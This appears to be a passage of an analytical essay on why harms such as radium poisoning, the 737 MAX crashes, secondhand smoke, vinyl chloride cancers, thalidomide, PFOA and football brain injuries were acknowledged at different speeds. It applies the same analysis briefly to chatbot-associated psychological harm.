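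The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Bailey charged that radium taken by mouth was poisonous and caused serious disease. Much of the evidence came from the dial painters, whose deaths had led experts to denounce the internal use of radium. Their cases also made it possible to diagnose Byers, because the man who recognised his symptoms would have known them from the dial painters. According to Time, this was Joseph Steiner, an X-ray specialist who had seen several of the women from U.S. Radium. HistoryNet credits Frederick Flinn, who had examined Fryer on the company's behalf.

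The order was narrow because the Federal Trade Commission's job was to prevent unfair competition. Another case in the same volume of its decisions, *Ebroclo Shirt Co., Inc*, concerns a firm that passed off its shirts as English broadcloth. Bailey had to stop claiming that Radithor was harmless, or that it relieved any of more than a hundred complaints from deafness to wrinkles, but he could still sell it. He had probably stopped making it already, since ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*, a page from the university consortium's museum of radiation, dates the end of the business to 1930 or early 1931. Bailey then ran three more companies that sold radioactive products to the public.

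Byers may have influenced the case more while he was alive than by his death. Bailey gave up his defence in the same month as the interview, and ORAU links the two events, although Bailey had already closed his business and so had less reason to fight. Byers's death did have some consequences. The New Zealand Herald's *Radium Water* (1932) reported that US food and drug officials had warned the public against radium water. According to Coursey, the American Medical Association withdrew its approval of internal radium in 1932, eighteen years after granting it and eight years after Blum's first paper on the dial painters' illness. If it did so after Byers died in March, the withdrawal is probably the best sign that one rich man's death counted for more than the women's deaths.

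The news also alarmed health officials in Los Angeles, where many firms sold radium cures. ORAU's *Robley Evans in the Wild West* relates that the physicist Robert Millikan referred them to a graduate student, Robley Evans. Evans later measured the radium in former dial painters and others, and data on 27 cases became the basis of the 1941 limit. Byers's death may have contributed indirectly to a safety standard nine years later. Congress did not require manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe until 1938, after a different medicine had killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

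The usual denials followed Byers's death, even though he was wealthy. His physiotherapist insisted that blood diseases had killed him, and Bailey defended himself by saying that he sold Radithor on doctors' prescriptions. New York's mayor, James Walker, announced that he would keep drinking his own radioactive water.

The cases of Byers and the dial painters also differed in ways unrelated to social standing. The Commission could pursue false advertising without waiting for a customer to sue, while the women had to overcome a two-year limit on suing, in a state whose laws provided no compensation for previously unknown occupational diseases. Bailey was a small trader whom courts had twice punished for fraud, and nobody needed his product, whereas about 120 firms bought luminous paint from U.S. Radium and the armed forces wanted the dials. Radithor would therefore have been easier to act against,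 whoever drank it. Finally, Byers fell ill after Martland and others had been publishing for five years. If he had been the first victim, his doctors might never have identified the cause.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, nearly all of them Indonesian. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people from more than 30 countries, including 18 Canadians, eight Americans and about 20 United Nations staff. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down and that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

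After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded airlines of an existing procedure that would stop the nose-down movement. When Indonesian investigators published their preliminary findings in November, the company stressed that mechanics had worked on the aircraft repeatedly, and that the crew of its previous flight had used the procedure when the same fault occurred. Boeing also said the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. Its account of the previous flight was accurate, but it suggested that better pilots would have survived.

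Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, predicted in an analysis dated 3 December 2018 that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, roughly one every three years, if Boeing left the software unchanged. They assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly. The FAA decided that its emergency instructions to pilots made the aircraft safe enough to fly until Boeing had corrected the software. The Ethiopian crash happened fourteen weeks after the analysis. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, when a House of Representatives committee released it.

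Two earlier groundings suggest that the FAA acts faster after incidents at home, and that it might have grounded the MAX if the first crash had killed 189 Americans. In 1979 it grounded the DC-10 within two weeks of a crash in Chicago that killed 273 people. In 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 after batteries failed on two aircraft, one of them in Boston, although nobody died. But the evidence in those cases also differed. Inspectors had found damage on other DC-10s, and pilots had no procedure to prevent a battery fire on the 787. Between the two MAX crashes, in November 2018, the pilots' union at American Airlines confronted Boeing managers about the undisclosed software, but the aircraft kept flying.

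After the Ethiopian crash, regulators grounded the MAX within three days. China acted on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and Canada and the United States on 13 March. As late as 12 March, the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It said it changed its mind because satellite data showed the two flights had followed similar paths and wreckage from the site supported the same conclusion. The families had not yet had time to organise. The passengers' nationalities may have added to the public alarm, but the new evidence is enough to explain the decision.

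On 4 April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged that false sensor data had activated MCAS on both flights, and apologised for the deaths. That was more than five months after the Lion Air crash but only 25 days after the Ethiopian one. Some politicians continued to blame the pilots. In May, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said pilots trained in the United States could have handled the situation.

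The families' standing probably mattered more afterwards. Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American who died on the Ethiopian flight, was a great-niece of Ralph Nader, the best-known consumer campaigner in the United States. Her father, Michael Stumo, testified to a House subcommittee in July 2019, as did Paul Njoroge, who lived in Canada and had lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law. Njoroge accused Boeing of blaming foreign pilots to distract attention from the aircraft's design. That October, relatives holding photographs of the dead sat behind Muilenburg while senators questioned him. They also lobbied for a law, which Congress passed in December 2020, requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems such as MCAS.

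Families in Indonesia had much less access to the people making these decisions. Some had signed away their right to sue Boeing in return for about $90,000 from the airline's insurers. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability in a Chicago court for the Ethiopian crash, having already settled most of the Lion Air claims without a comparable admission. The families' standing did not affect every payment, since Boeing's January 2021 settlement of a criminal charge set aside $500 million for the families of all 346 victims.

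Two crashes are also much stronger evidence than one. After the Lion Air crash, poor maintenance at a single airline was a plausible explanation. That became hard to believe once a second new aircraft crashed in the same way at an airline with a good reputation. The Ethiopian crash also showed that the FAA's instructions to pilots had not solved the problem. By the time Congress acted, the MAX had been out of service for well over a year, at great cost to an important American exporter, so legislators had reasons of their own to look into its certification.

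### Smokers and the people around them

Smokers were easier to blame for their illness than the people who breathed their smoke, but the evidence that tobacco harmed smokers was stronger. Studies published in 1950 showed that smokers were many times more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer. The first substantial studies of non-smokers who lived with smokers, from Japan and Greece, didn't appear until 1981, and the US Surgeon General's 2006 report put the increase in their risk at only 20 to 30%. Smoking also kills far more smokers than non-smokers. The Surgeon General's 2014 report attributed about 480,000 American deaths a year to smoking, of which about 41,000 were from other people's smoke.

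| Stage, in the United States | Smokers | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial evidence | 1950 | 1981 |
| National rule | 1966, warnings on packets | 1988, smoking ban on short flights |
| Compensation | 2001, first smoker collects damages | 1997, flight attendants' settlement |
| Plain acknowledgement by Philip Morris, the largest company | 1999 | 2017, under a court order |

Counting from 1950 for smokers and 1981 for bystanders, bystanders waited less time for a national rule (seven years against 16), compensation (16 against 51) and acknowledgement (36 against 49). Some restrictions came even before the evidence. The federal government required airlines to provide no-smoking sections from 1973, when hardly anyone had studied whether breathing other people's smoke caused disease.

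A warning on a packet left the decision to the smoker, whereas the ban on in-flight smoking removed the smoke. The warnings later helped the companies in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the federal labelling law blocked many claims over inadequate warnings. Jurors could also blame smokers. In 1988 a New Jersey jury found Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, 80% responsible for her own illness. It awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeal court overturned the award.

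The tobacco industry understood the difference early. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, told the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, that cigarette companies had withstood earlier measures because these concerned what smokers did to themselves. It warned that harm to non-smokers was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. This is unusually direct evidence for the standing view because it was private advice about what the companies had to fear.

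Flight attendants were well placed to make use of this. They could not leave the cabin, and nobody could say they had chosen to smoke. Their union supported a ban on flights of two hours or less, which the House approved in 1987 by 198 votes to 193. The ban's sponsor, Richard Durbin, was 14 when his father, a smoker, died of lung cancer, so a smoker's death helped to motivate a rule for bystanders. Members of Congress also had a personal interest, because they flew often and breathed the same air. From 1990 the ban covered almost all domestic flights.

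Two lawsuits in Miami are an even closer comparison because the same lawyers, Stanley and Susan Rosenblatt, brought both. In 1991 they sued the tobacco companies on behalf of about 60,000 non-smoking flight attendants. The lead plaintiff, Norma Broin, had never smoked and had developed lung cancer at 32. The companies settled for $300 million during the trial in 1997. In 1994 the Rosenblatts sued on behalf of Florida's sick smokers. The companies fought that case to a verdict, and in 2000 the jury awarded $145 billion, which the appeal courts threw out.

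The flight attendants did not clearly do better than the smokers, however. Their $300 million went to a medical research foundation, and those who wanted damages had to sue individually. Most who went to trial lost, because they still had to prove that cabin smoke had caused their own illness. The Florida Supreme Court let smokers rely on some findings from their failed class action, and in 2015 three companies paid $100 million to settle about 400 of the resulting cases. The largest payments went to state governments, which sued over the cost of treating smokers. The companies could not argue that a state had chosen to smoke, and in 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

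The bystanders had other advantages besides being blameless. By 1981 scientists had known for decades that tobacco smoke caused cancer, so a smaller dose was plausibly dangerous too. Banning smoking on flights cost tobacco companies much less than banning cigarettes would have. Smoke also irritates people immediately, and by the late 1980s about seven in ten American adults did not smoke. Legislators could therefore please most voters by restricting smoking in shared spaces, even if those voters cared more about the smell than about flight attendants' health.

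## The view that recognition depends on how clear the evidence is

On the clarity view, a company denies a harm as long as it can point to another plausible cause and concedes when it no longer can, whoever the victims are. If this is right, any quicker response to the later victims of radium and the 737 MAX was due to the evidence from earlier victims, and the later victims' own standing made little difference.

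How long a company can blame other causes depends on how rare the injury is among people who were never exposed to the product. This would explain why Britain accepted mesothelioma as an asbestos disease much faster than lung cancer, although both affected much the same workers. The time between exposure and injury also matters, because after twenty years workers have changed jobs and factories have changed their processes. Someone also has to count cases across many doctors' patients, since each doctor may see too few to notice a pattern.

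### Signature harms and background rates

Suppose a factory employs 1,000 people for ten years and a chemical there gives four of them a fatal disease. The table compares a disease that one person in 10 million gets each year with one that one person in 1,000 gets each year.

| | Very rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cases expected without the chemical | 0.001 | 10 |
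| Cases the chemical adds | 4 | 4 |
| Total cases, approximately | 4 | 14 |
| Chance of at least that many without the chemical | Less than one in a trillion | About one in seven |

The last row assumes that cases occur independently. If m is the expected number of cases, the chance of exactly k is then e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k! (the Poisson distribution).

The four cases of the very rare disease are a signature harm, meaning an injury so rare without the exposure that a few cases point to the cause. With the common disease, about one in seven harmless factories would have at least fourteen cases, so the owners could reasonably attribute the cases to chance. No one could tell which four of the fourteen people the chemical had killed, so each family could show only a 29% probability that the chemical caused the death. A court that requires more than 50% would reject all fourteen claims.

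Counting cases at more factories would settle whether the chemical was dangerous. In a hundred such factories, the chemical would raise the number of cases from about 1,000 to 1,400, too large an increase to plausibly be chance. But the factories might belong to rival companies, and an investigator would need access to all their records and a reason to look.

Researchers who study the side effects of medicines face the same problem. Jick (2008) explains in *Learning how to control biases in studies to identify adverse effects* that if a drug occasionally causes heart attacks in elderly people, even a randomised trial will miss the effect unless the trial is very large. But doctors may notice the harm without any formal study if a drug often causes a defect that is otherwise very rare.

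### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make the plastic PVC from a gas called vinyl chloride. On 22 January 1974 the American company B.F. Goodrich told the US government that it was investigating the deaths of three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky. They had died of liver angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels in the liver. The plant's doctor, John Creech, had in fact found four such deaths. According to *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), a report by the US public health agency CDC, the section where the men worked employed about 270 people, and the whole country had only about 25 cases a year. At the national rate, a workforce of that size would have one case in roughly 30,000 years.

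All four men had worked there for at least 14 years before they became ill. With a common disease, such a long delay would have made the cause very hard to trace. But doctors knew of only two other substances that specifically caused this cancer, arsenic and thorium dioxide, and none of the men had been exposed to either. The cluster was still easy to miss, because doctors had diagnosed two of the men with cirrhosis, a much more common liver disease, and found the cancer only at autopsy.

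The government acted quickly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, held a hearing on 15 February. Medical World News (1974) quoted an OSHA official as saying, "There is no use denying it." On 5 April, 73 days after Goodrich's disclosure, OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air, down from 500. It reduced the limit to 1 ppm later that year. Falk and Steenland (1998), in *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride*, describe how a substance that tens of thousands of workers had handled as relatively harmless became a known carcinogen. Falk had investigated the Louisville cases for the government.

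*Vinyl chloride*, a chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues in the second *Late lessons* volume, reports that Creech eventually found seven cases at the plant, all among men who climbed down into ten-foot-deep tanks to chip plastic off the walls. These victims were adults with little social standing, and they had accepted the job. If an industry responded only to high-status or sympathetic victims, these men would probably have waited much longer for recognition.

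The same chapter includes a recollection by Charlie Clutterbuck, a scientist who campaigned on the issue in Britain. He asks why the plastics industry spent so much on controlling vinyl chloride when coal miners and coke-oven workers, who suffered from lung diseases, never saw that kind of investment. One of his answers is that the cancer was so rare that its cause was beyond dispute. If vinyl chloride had caused lung cancer instead, he writes, "We may not know even today." The comparison is useful because miners and plastics workers had fairly similar standing. But Clutterbuck also points out that Britain had only about a dozen vinyl chloride and PVC plants, which made the hazard cheaper to control than one found in every workshop.

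### What the vinyl chloride companies already knew

The response looks much slower if one counts from when the industry privately knew of the danger. In May 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, V. K. Rowe, told Goodrich that breathing 500 ppm of vinyl chloride would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. Dow published its animal experiments in 1961, and its toxicologists recommended a limit of 50 ppm. In 1970 an Italian doctor, P. L. Viola, reported cancers in rats that had breathed 30,000 ppm. Another Italian, Cesare Maltoni, then found cancers at 250 ppm, half the legal limit for American workers.

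American and European manufacturers discussed Maltoni's results in Washington in November 1972, under an agreement to keep them secret. Before describing the research, a representative of the British company ICI insisted that everyone clear note paper from the tables. According to an industry memo published by the American broadcaster PBS, Dow considered the rat results "probably undeniable". The memo's writer then compared the companies' limited liability to their employees with their far greater liability to people who used vinyl chloride in aerosol cans.

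The secrecy kept evidence from government scientists. In January 1973 a federal research institute ordered companies to submit what they knew about the gas. At a meeting that July, industry representatives mentioned Viola's rats but left out the cancers at 250 ppm. Maltoni had presented his early results in Bologna in April, but regulators do not seem to have noticed. In February 1974 the CDC still wrote that the concentrations in the Italian experiments far exceeded what workers were likely to encounter. That was true of Viola's experiment but not of Maltoni's.

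A binding rule came 73 days after the disclosure, nearly 17 months after the Washington meeting and almost 15 years after Rowe's letter. The 1959 evidence concerned other kinds of injury and did not show that the gas caused cancer. But the companies had evidence of cancer at ordinary workplace levels well before they disclosed the deaths.

An earlier disease at the same plant is harder for the clarity view to explain. In 1964 a worker complained to Creech of painfully tender fingers, and Creech found four cases of acroosteolysis, in which the bones of the fingers waste away. The disease is extremely rare, and all four men worked in the same area. A consultant told Goodrich that this was an entirely new occupational disease. The company's medical director then asked a doctor at another plant to check for it "as quietly as possible". By 1966 the manufacturers had heard at a private meeting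 that 6% of the workers who cleaned the vats were affected.

In 1967 Goodrich's researchers wrote an article on 31 cases. Creech later testified that the first draft he saw had identified vinyl chloride as the cause, but the published version did not. Two years later a committee of the chemical manufacturers' association voted seven to three against accepting a university report on the disease, then accepted it once the text stated that the cause was unknown. The legal limit for vinyl chloride exposure in the United States stayed at 500 ppm until 1974.

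The bone disease and the cancer involved the same company, doctor, chemical and kind of worker. Both were signature harms, yet only the cancer led to prompt disclosure and a rule. One difference is that the cancer killed people. Regulation had also changed. In 1964 no federal agency could set a binding limit for the industry, but by 1974 OSHA existed and the companies were under an order to submit information. Soffritti and colleagues also stress that unions, environmental groups and journalists had become more active. The evidence of the bone disease was clear enough to the companies' own doctors, but outsiders did not have it. An industry may therefore learn of a signature harm quickly without acknowledging it publicly. It can keep denying the harm until people outside the industry can see the evidence and act on it.

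### The other cancers from vinyl chloride

Researchers have also linked vinyl chloride to cancers of the lung and brain, which are much more common than angiosarcoma. Companies were able to dispute these links for longer, as the clarity view would predict.

A study that the industry commissioned in 1974 found that vinyl workers died at only 75% of the rate of American men in general. But the general population includes people too ill to work, so this comparison can hide a real hazard. Government experts also objected that the study had left out about three quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. Joseph Wagoner, an independent investigator, traced more of these workers and calculated that they had 57% more cancer deaths than expected. Including many recent recruits in a study can conceal an increase in a common cancer, but four cases of a cancer as rare as angiosarcoma would still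 be noticeable.

Sass (2005) argued that later reviews kept playing down the risks to organs other than the liver, and criticised a government assessment that cut the estimated cancer potency of vinyl chloride tenfold. But the companies' doubts may have been partly justified. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, linked the gas to brain and lung cancer in 1979. In 2008 its experts confirmed that the gas causes angiosarcoma and a more common liver cancer, but found no strong evidence that it causes brain cancer, because the studies disagreed and the numbers were small. When a disease is common, for decades it can be hard for outsiders to tell honest uncertainty from deliberate obstruction.

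### Thalidomide's two injuries

Thalidomide caused two quite different injuries, so it allows a comparison within a single drug. The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold it from late 1957 as Contergan, a sedative it advertised as completely harmless.

Nerve damage in adults came to light first. In October 1959 a neurologist told Grünenthal about three patients who had taken Contergan for a year and developed polyneuritis, an inflammation of the nerves. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, the company replied that it knew of no such side effects, although its representatives had been receiving reports of cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (Ruthenberg, 2016) quotes an internal document of April 1960 in which the company's head of research, Heinrich Mückter, wrote that it must do everything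 to avoid having the drug put on prescription. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases. Grünenthal did not take steps to make the drug prescription-only until then, some 19 months after the neurologist's warning.

The other injury was phocomelia, in which babies are born with very short or missing limbs. On 15 November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz telephoned Mückter and told him the drug had to come off the market. Grünenthal announced the drug's withdrawal 11 days later.

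Infants are about as close to Christie's ideal victim as anyone can be, so the standing view predicts this difference, but so does the clarity view. Nerve damage has many other causes, and in patients taking the drug it typically appeared after a year or more. When a Munich gynaecologist saw a child with phocomelia of the arms and legs in 1959, he could find no similar case in the German literature or in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913.

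Figures from Hamburg illustrate how much the type of injury mattered. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that the new malformation affected 0.17% of newborns there, while other malformations had not increased. The Australian obstetrician William McBride put the normal rate of congenital abnormalities at about 1.5%. If thalidomide had caused the same number of injuries but spread them across familiar abnormalities, the total would have risen by only about a ninth. Doctors might have taken years to notice, even though the victims would still have been babies.

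The infants' injuries were also much more severe than the nerve damage. Because the infants attracted more sympathy and had a rarer injury as well, the thalidomide case can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. That would require either a rare injury in adults with little standing or a common injury in infants. The Louisville cancers are a fair example of the first.

The last days before the withdrawal fit neither view neatly. On 24 November Lenz met company representatives and officials in Düsseldorf, and Grünenthal agreed only to a label warning against use in pregnancy. After the company's representatives left, the officials decided that the drug had to be removed from every household. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that Grünenthal announced the withdrawal within hours of a newspaper story on 26 November. The company told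 the West German medical association that "press reports have undermined the basis of scientific discussion". The evidence had hardly changed in those two days. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still doubted that thalidomide was responsible. The evidence persuaded the officials, but the company seems to have withdrawn the drug because of the publicity. Publicity alone was not enough either, since earlier newspaper reports of nerve damage had not led to a withdrawal.

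Even this distinctive defect went unexplained for a long time. Jick gives an estimate of 9,000 babies born with it before doctors recognised the cause. In Germany Contergan did not need a prescription until 1961, and many mothers had forgotten taking a tablet or two, or had taken a mixture without knowing that it contained thalidomide. One parent gave Lenz a list of ten drugs that did not include thalidomide. In August 1961 another paediatrician found Contergan in five of his twenty case histories, but he ignored the connection because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used the drug widely without any such births.

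In Sydney, McBride had better records. He worked at a hospital with about 4,000 births a year, where he had never seen phocomelia before May 1961. After three cases in five weeks, he went through the mothers' notes and found that thalidomide was the only drug all three had received. The hospital stopped using it on 13 June, 40 days after the first of the three births. The babies in Germany deserved just as much sympathy, but the Sydney hospital could act sooner because one doctor had seen all three babies and could look up what their mothers had taken.

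### Whether clear evidence depends on standing

The main objection to the clarity view is that evidence becomes clear only after someone has decided whom to examine, whose complaints to believe and which cases to count. The victims' standing can influence all of these decisions. If it does, clarity and standing are not rival explanations, because standing helps determine how clear the evidence becomes.

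Doctors attributed the first deaths among the radium dial painters to other causes, so anyone counting deaths from radium at the time would have found none. Jan Vandenbroucke writes in an article for the James Lind Library that several of the babies affected by thalidomide were children of colleagues and acquaintances of Lenz, a paediatrician. Lenz might have investigated anyway, but he heard about these babies without having to search for them, and he was likely to believe their parents.

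This objection has some force, but victims can also be counted for reasons unrelated to their standing. The Louisville workers cleaned tanks, and Creech noticed their cancers because Goodrich employed him to examine the workers. Hairdressers breathed vinyl chloride too, since some hair sprays contained it until the mid-1970s. Soffritti and colleagues cite reports from 1981 and 2009 of cancer among hairdressers. Hairdressers probably had no less standing than tank cleaners, but they worked in thousands of separate salons, and no company doctor saw them all.

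A victim's standing also cannot make every kind of evidence clear. A senator's lung cancer is no easier to trace to a particular chemical than a labourer's. But a prominent or sympathetic victim can persuade someone to pay for a large study. This suggests that standing should matter least for signature harms, which one attentive doctor may be enough to identify, and most for common illnesses, whose cause can't be identified until an institution studies thousands of people. The histories of vinyl chloride and thalidomide are consistent with this, but two cases are too few to establish it. In both, companies also deliberately obscured the evidence, which was easier when the victims had no independent doctors or lawyers.

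### Where psychological injury falls

Depression, delusions and suicidal crises are not rare, and all of them occur without chatbots. When a product has hundreds of millions of users, some will become psychotic in any given month by coincidence. A handful of AI-associated delusions, meaning delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, therefore cannot reveal a cause in the way that four angiosarcomas did. People with delusions have often incorporated the technology of their time, so a delusion about the chatbot itself does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it.

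Distress can also lead people to use a chatbot in the first place, which makes it harder to tell whether the chatbot harmed them. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, point out that doctors may miss a side effect that looks the same as the disease they are treating. Their example is a drug for irregular heartbeat that causes an irregular heartbeat. If a lonely or depressed person gets worse after months of talking to a chatbot, they might have got worse without it. Early psychosis may lead someone to use a chatbot more, in which case the heavy use would be a symptom.

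The time between exposure and injury is more favourable to recognition. A crisis that develops over weeks or months is easier to connect with a product than a cancer that appears after 14 years, at least when the crisis begins suddenly. Dependence is harder to date because it develops gradually. The record of exposure is also much better than the one Lenz had, since many chatbot conversations leave a transcript with dates and times. Investigators could read what the chatbot wrote before and during the crisis, but the companies hold most of these records, as the vinyl chloride manufacturers held theirs.

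Cases are hard to count because the users have no plant doctor and psychiatrists have nothing like the autopsies at Louisville. A diagnosis depends largely on what patients and their families report, and people may be especially reluctant to believe someone who has had delusions. The victims' standing could therefore matter more here than it did with angiosarcoma. But harm can still be detected when the background rate is high. Stricker and Psaty note that hepatitis, which has many other causes, is among the most common reasons for withdrawing a drug, and that most withdrawals rest on case reports alone.

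If recognition depends on how clear the evidence is, AI companies should be able to dispute individual cases of delusion or suicide for years, even after their own records have given them grounds for concern. Trauma among workers who review disturbing material for AI companies should be easier to recognise, because their employers know who they are and what they have seen, and could examine all of them, as Goodrich did with its workers in Louisville.

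## The view that recognition depends on cost and organised pressure

The cost view holds that a company acknowledges a harm when denying it has become more expensive than admitting it. This would explain why the vinyl chloride manufacturers kept quiet for more than a year about cancers in rats, although Dow privately found the results hard to dispute. Evidence puts little pressure on a company until someone can use it in a court, a newspaper or a legislature. Organised groups matter because they can do this, while few injured people can do it alone.

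Sympathetic victims also matter in this view because they influence jurors and legislators, which makes denial more expensive even if nobody at the company feels sorry for them.

### The comparison between denial and admission

Denying a harm is the cheaper course for a company as long as

p × (D + S + G) < C + A

Here p is the chance that outsiders will discover the harm and hold the company responsible. If they do, the company expects to pay damages and fines (D), lose sales (S) and bear the cost of new regulation (G). C is the cost of a remedy, such as a safer design. A is the cost of admitting fault, mostly claims from injured people who would otherwise have lost or never sued. All amounts are present values, so a penalty due in thirty years counts for much less than the same penalty due tomorrow.

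| Term | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Chance of being held responsible (p) | Lawyers who sue can demand internal files, a leak can make the files public without a lawsuit, and campaigners put victims in touch with one another |
| Damages (D) | Jurors may award more to a sympathetic victim, and proof that the company knew of the danger can add punitive damages |
| Lost sales (S) | Press coverage and boycotts drive customers away |
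| Regulation (G) | Hearings, campaigns and approaching elections make a strict rule more likely |
| Remedy (C) | A cheap substitute lowers the cost, as does a rule that binds competitors too |
| Admission (A) | Open claims raise the cost, and a settlement that closes them lowers it |

A company can pay for a remedy or compensate victims without admitting fault or explaining why. The cost view therefore predicts that product changes and compensation will often come before public acknowledgement. It also predicts that companies will become more candid after they have settled most of the claims, because an admission can then add little to what they owe.

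### DuPont's decision in 1984

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, put figures on a simpler version of this comparison, using internal documents that lawyers had obtained from DuPont, a chemical company that made Teflon with a toxic chemical called PFOA. By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year it learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water of nearby communities. Executives could have stopped using PFOA or burned off the waste, but they carried on as before, and DuPont doubled production.

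An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total at 1984 values. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in known fines and settlements, most of it in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8% a year, the return on a safe investment in 1984, those payments were worth only about $100 million when the executives met. Even if the executives had foreseen every payment, they would have expected the incinerator to save money only if they put the chance of being caught above about 19% (18.8 ÷ 100).

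Delay accounts for much of this. If each payment had come due ten years earlier, it would have been worth about two and a half times as much in 1984 (1.098^10), and the incinerator would have been worth buying at any chance above 7.4%. Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million of harm, so society would have gained from the incinerator in any case.

They argue that executives must have thought detection unlikely. When the US environmental regulator offered a partial amnesty in 1991, companies sent in 11,000 reports of chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. It took a good deal of luck to expose DuPont. The victims' lawyer, Robert Bilott, normally defended chemical companies and knew where to look in their files. DuPont's staff had written unguarded emails without realising that a court could demand them. West Virginia's highest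 court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team then used settlement money to pay about 65,000 residents to take part in a health study. The study linked PFOA to six diseases, and in 2017 DuPont settled about 3,500 lawsuits for $670 million.

This is good evidence that denial can be profitable, but weaker evidence that DuPont's executives chose it for that reason. No document records how likely they thought they were to be caught. The run of luck also makes detection look less likely than it was, since another lawyer or leak might have exposed the company. The documents give clearer evidence of the company's attitude to research. In 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

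### Brain damage in American football

In 1928 Harrison Martland, the medical examiner who had investigated the radium dial painters, described lasting brain damage in boxers whom fight fans called "punch drunk". Football players also take many blows to the head, but the National Football League (NFL) did not set up a committee on brain injury until 1994, and it chose a rheumatologist, Elliot Pellman, to chair it. From 2003 the committee published a series of papers that found no sign of lasting harm to players from repeated concussions. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the committee's data had left out more than 100 diagnosed concussions. The league replied that it had never claimed the data included every concussion.

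Mike Webster, who had won four championships with the Pittsburgh Steelers, died in 2002 at 50 after years of memory loss and confusion. The pathologist Bennet Omalu examined his brain and reported in a 2005 paper that Webster had chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative disease linked to repeated blows to the head. Doctors can confirm CTE only after death. Three members of the league's committee asked the journal to retract the paper.

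Yet by 2000 the board of the players' retirement plan, on which the team owners and the players' union have equal votes, had accepted that head injuries from football had disabled Webster by damaging his brain, and had awarded him benefits. It also paid at least two other former players on similar grounds. The board therefore compensated a few men about nine years before the league publicly conceded anything.

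| Shift | Date | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits for Webster | By 2000 | His own claim, supported by doctors |
| Stricter rules on returning to play, and a first concession by a spokesman | December 2009 | The league's survey of retired players and a congressional hearing |
| Settlement with former players | August 2013 | Lawsuits by more than 4,500 of them |
| Senior official acknowledges the link with CTE | March 2016 | Court approval of the settlement, then a question from a congresswoman |

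Shortly before the 2009 changes, a survey that the league had paid for found that retired players aged 30 to 49 reported memory-related diseases at 19 times the usual rate. At a House hearing in October, Linda Sánchez compared the league to the tobacco industry, and Maxine Waters proposed reviewing its exemption from competition law, which lets teams sell their television rights jointly. By the end of the year, the league committee's two chairmen had resigned, and a league spokesman had said it was obvious that concussions could lead to long-term problems. Players did not begin their mass lawsuits until 2011, so the pressure in 2009 came from Congress and the press. The survey was also new evidence, and it was hard for the league to dismiss as the work of critics because the league had funded it.

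By the summer of 2013 thousands of former players were accusing the league of concealing the danger. The league agreed to pay $765 million, less than a tenth of its yearly revenue, and admitted no liability. It settled before the players' lawyers could demand its internal files. A judge worried that the money would run out, so the league removed the cap, and the court approved a deal worth about $1 billion in April 2015.

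Eleven months later Jeff Miller, the league's head of health and safety, told a congressional panel that football was linked to CTE. ESPN's *NFL acknowledges, for first time, link between football, brain disease* reported that no senior league official had conceded this before. The science had not changed much in the preceding weeks. CBS News' *NFL Exec Admits To CTE-Football Head Trauma Link* reported that, during the week of that year's Super Bowl, a doctor on the league's committee had declined to link football to CTE.

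The cost view explains the timing of the NFL's admission fairly well, because the settlement had already fixed what most players could claim. It covered CTE only in men who had died before the court approved it, and an earlier admission might have made that limit harder to negotiate. But appeals were still pending in March 2016, and Jacobo and Katersky (2016), in *The Next Step After Senior NFL Official Acknowledges Link*, reported that some retired players hoped the admission would change the terms. A league that cared only about cost would have waited a few more months. The league may not have planned the admission, since Miller was answering a direct question from Representative Jan Schakowsky, who repeated it when he hedged. A spokesman did confirm the next day that Miller had given the league's view, according to the Albert Lea Tribune's *NFL links football and CTE; could it affect $1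 billion deal?* (2016).

Famous players' deaths kept the subject in the news, but none of the shifts came soon after one. The league disputed Webster's diagnosis even though he was in the sport's Hall of Fame. When Junior Seau, one of the best-known players of his generation, died in 2012, more than a thousand former players had already sued.

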